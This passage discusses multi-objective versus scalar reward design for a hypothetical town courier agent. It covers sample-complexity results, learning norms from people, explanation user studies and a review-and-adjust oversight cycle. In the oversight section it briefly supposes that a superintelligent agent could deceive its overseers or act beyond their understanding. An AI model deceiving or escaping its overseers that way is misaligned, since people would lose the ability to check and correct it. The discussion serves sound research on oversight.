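Preparing for many priorities might seem to require many times as much experience. Two results from the autumn of 2026 show that it need not. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy for each of M known rewards with roughly log M times the experience that one reward requires. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, covers every weighted mixture of m known rewards, not only the rewards on the list. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the number of samples needed in the worst case is

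(S × A × H³ / ε²) × min(S, 1 + ln m)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and ε how far each policy may fall short of the best. H is 1/(1 − γ), a measure of how far ahead the agent looks. Going from one objective to twenty raises the last factor from 1 to about 4, whereas earlier bounds for the same problem grew in proportion to the number of objectives. Doubling H has a larger effect, multiplying the total by 8.

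The growth is slow because similar weightings need similar data. Changing every reward by at most a small amount η changes an agent's discounted total by at most Hη. Wang shows that averaging a limited number k of the m listed rewards, with repeats allowed, can come within η of any mixture of them. There are at most mᵏ such averages, and the data needed to cover them all grows with the logarithm of that number, k ln m.

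This supports the critics, but defenders of the hypothesis can also use the method to make their case. The learner samples every action in every state equally often, ignoring the rewards. When someone requests a particular weighting, it combines the rewards into a single number and plans to maximize it. A scalar agent could adapt in the same way if it kept what it had learned about the world and received the formula for its new reward. The critics' objection therefore applies best to an agent that has neither that knowledge nor the formula.

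The bounds also assume a simulator that can start from any state, few enough states to list in a table, and weighted sums of objectives. They limit the number of samples but not the computing time, so they do not show that a large neural network would adapt as efficiently.

### A norm that nobody foresaw

Suppose that a year after training, the town decides the courier should avoid the street outside a school when children are arriving. Neither a courier with adjustable priorities nor one with a vector reward will do so until someone adds the new norm. The critics point out that a multi-objective agent can learn about things that do not yet affect its utility. But someone first has to decide which things to measure.

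*Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated submarine that balances the value of treasure against the time taken to reach it. The treasure lies on both sides of the map, and policies with almost the same scores can go in opposite directions. If one side were another country's waters, the direction would matter greatly, but neither score would reflect it.

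They propose finding such cases by recording 50 runs of each policy, summarising the behaviour with a neural network, and flagging pairs of policies that score alike but behave differently. The method cannot determine whether a difference matters, so a person still has to check, but it gives the town a chance to notice a missing norm before an incident reveals it.

A good record of the world helps more than either form of reward. Wang also proved that one set of samples is enough for every bounded reward, including rewards nobody had thought of when collecting the data, if a factor of about S replaces 1 + ln m. In a town with 400 states, that factor is about 100 times the one for mixtures of twenty known rewards. If the states record the courier's street and the time of day, the town can add the school rule and plan again.

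Designers can also learn objectives from people instead of listing them all. Adikari and colleagues built an agent that learns a separate reward model for each teacher. It rescores its stored experience whenever new feedback changes a model, so old experience stays useful as a teacher's judgements become clearer. In a small test with human feedback, the researchers themselves acted as two teachers, one who preferred fast running and one who preferred calm movement. Each teacher compared 200 pairs of clips in under half an hour, and the agent learned a policy that balanced the two preferences.

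The set of teachers stayed the same throughout each run, so the experiments do not show how well the agent would cope with a new norm halfway through. The main results also use, for each teacher, whichever of the agent's six policies served that teacher best. This is fair if each person can choose a policy, but a town with one courier needs a single policy that everyone can accept.

Designers might even learn from people's answers that an objective is missing. Drago and colleagues' method, which lets people call two options incomparable, assumes that the designer knows the number of objectives. They suggest that the designer could estimate this number by testing how well different models predict answers held back from training. But finding the smallest number of objectives that fits a set of comparisons is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

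### Whether separate objectives make choices easier to explain

The critics also claim that a vector reward makes an agent's choices easier to explain. A single-objective agent can report only that its action had the highest expected reward, whereas a multi-objective agent can report what it gave up and what it would have done under another trade-off. User studies support part of this claim.

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, asked 99 people to judge whether a delivery robot's route was the best for a given set of priorities. Everyone saw the route and its expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Half also saw explanations that compared it with alternatives, such as a route that would save five minutes but add 0.4 expected collisions.

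The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8, which the paper wrongly describes as making people 3.8 times as likely to be right. For a typical participant and question, the fitted model implies that the chance of a correct answer rose from about 68% to 89% when the route suited the priorities, and from about 44% to 75% when it did not. The second increase matters more for oversight, because those are the cases in which a person needs to step in.

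Both groups saw a separate number for each objective, so the benefit came from the comparison with alternatives. The robot's planner minimised a weighted sum, which means an agent with a single merged objective can provide such explanations too.

The same is true of the agents in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022). They predicted each part of their reward separately, such as the parts for speeding up and changing lanes, and then chose the action with the highest sum. In studies with 127 and 159 participants, people who saw the separate predictions were better at identifying an agent's top priority. One driving agent received a reward of 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw the predictions compared its priorities correctly about half the time, while those who saw only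 videos did so about a fifth of the time. Their confidence and satisfaction did not increase accordingly, so designers cannot rely on users to say which explanations help them.

Neither study compared an agent trained on a vector reward with one trained on a scalar reward. They show that keeping the parts of a reward and displaying alternatives helps, and designers can do both with either kind of reward. Rajapakse and colleagues also report that methods for explaining multi-objective agents are scarce. A list of scores shows that a simulated robot traded energy for speed, but not that long leaps were the reason.

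### Who sets the trade-off, and who can revise it

The critics would use these explanations in what they call a review-and-adjust cycle. The agent first learns policies that suit different utility functions. An overseer selects a policy, the agent carries it out, and the overseer reviews the results and the agent's explanation. The overseer can then select another policy, change the utility function or add an objective. Reviews can follow incidents or take place regularly.

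If people complain about the courier's short cuts, the town can switch it to the longer route that afternoon, but if they complain about the school, the town has to add an objective and train or plan again. The critics accept that the cycle might fail with a superintelligent agent, which could deceive its overseers or act in ways too complex for them to follow. They also allow the overseer to be an AI system, or even the agent itself, which would leave people with much less control than if a person were the overseer.

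A scalar agent with adjustable priorities can go through the same cycle. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* objects that single-objective methods shift responsibility for trade-offs from the people with a stake in them to the developer. This criticism is fair when the merged reward is fixed, but not when the town can set its weights.

| Design | Who sets the trade-off | How people change it |
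|---|---|---|
| Fixed merged reward | The developer, before training | Write a new reward and train again |
| Priorities in the observation | Whoever controls the input, during use | Change the input, within the range used in training |
| Multi-policy learning | Whoever selects the policy, after training | Select another policy |
| Silver and Sutton's learned reward | A neural network, guided by users' feedback | Give more feedback and wait for the system to learn |

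The last design is the easiest for users, who only have to say whether they are satisfied. But a network combines the signals, so nobody can read off how many parcels justify an entry into the pedestrian zone. A vector agent whose utility function was a neural network would be just as hard to check. For a town that expects its priorities to change, the number of rewards the courier receives matters less than whether the objectives are kept separate, people can read the rule for combining them, and the town can change that rule.
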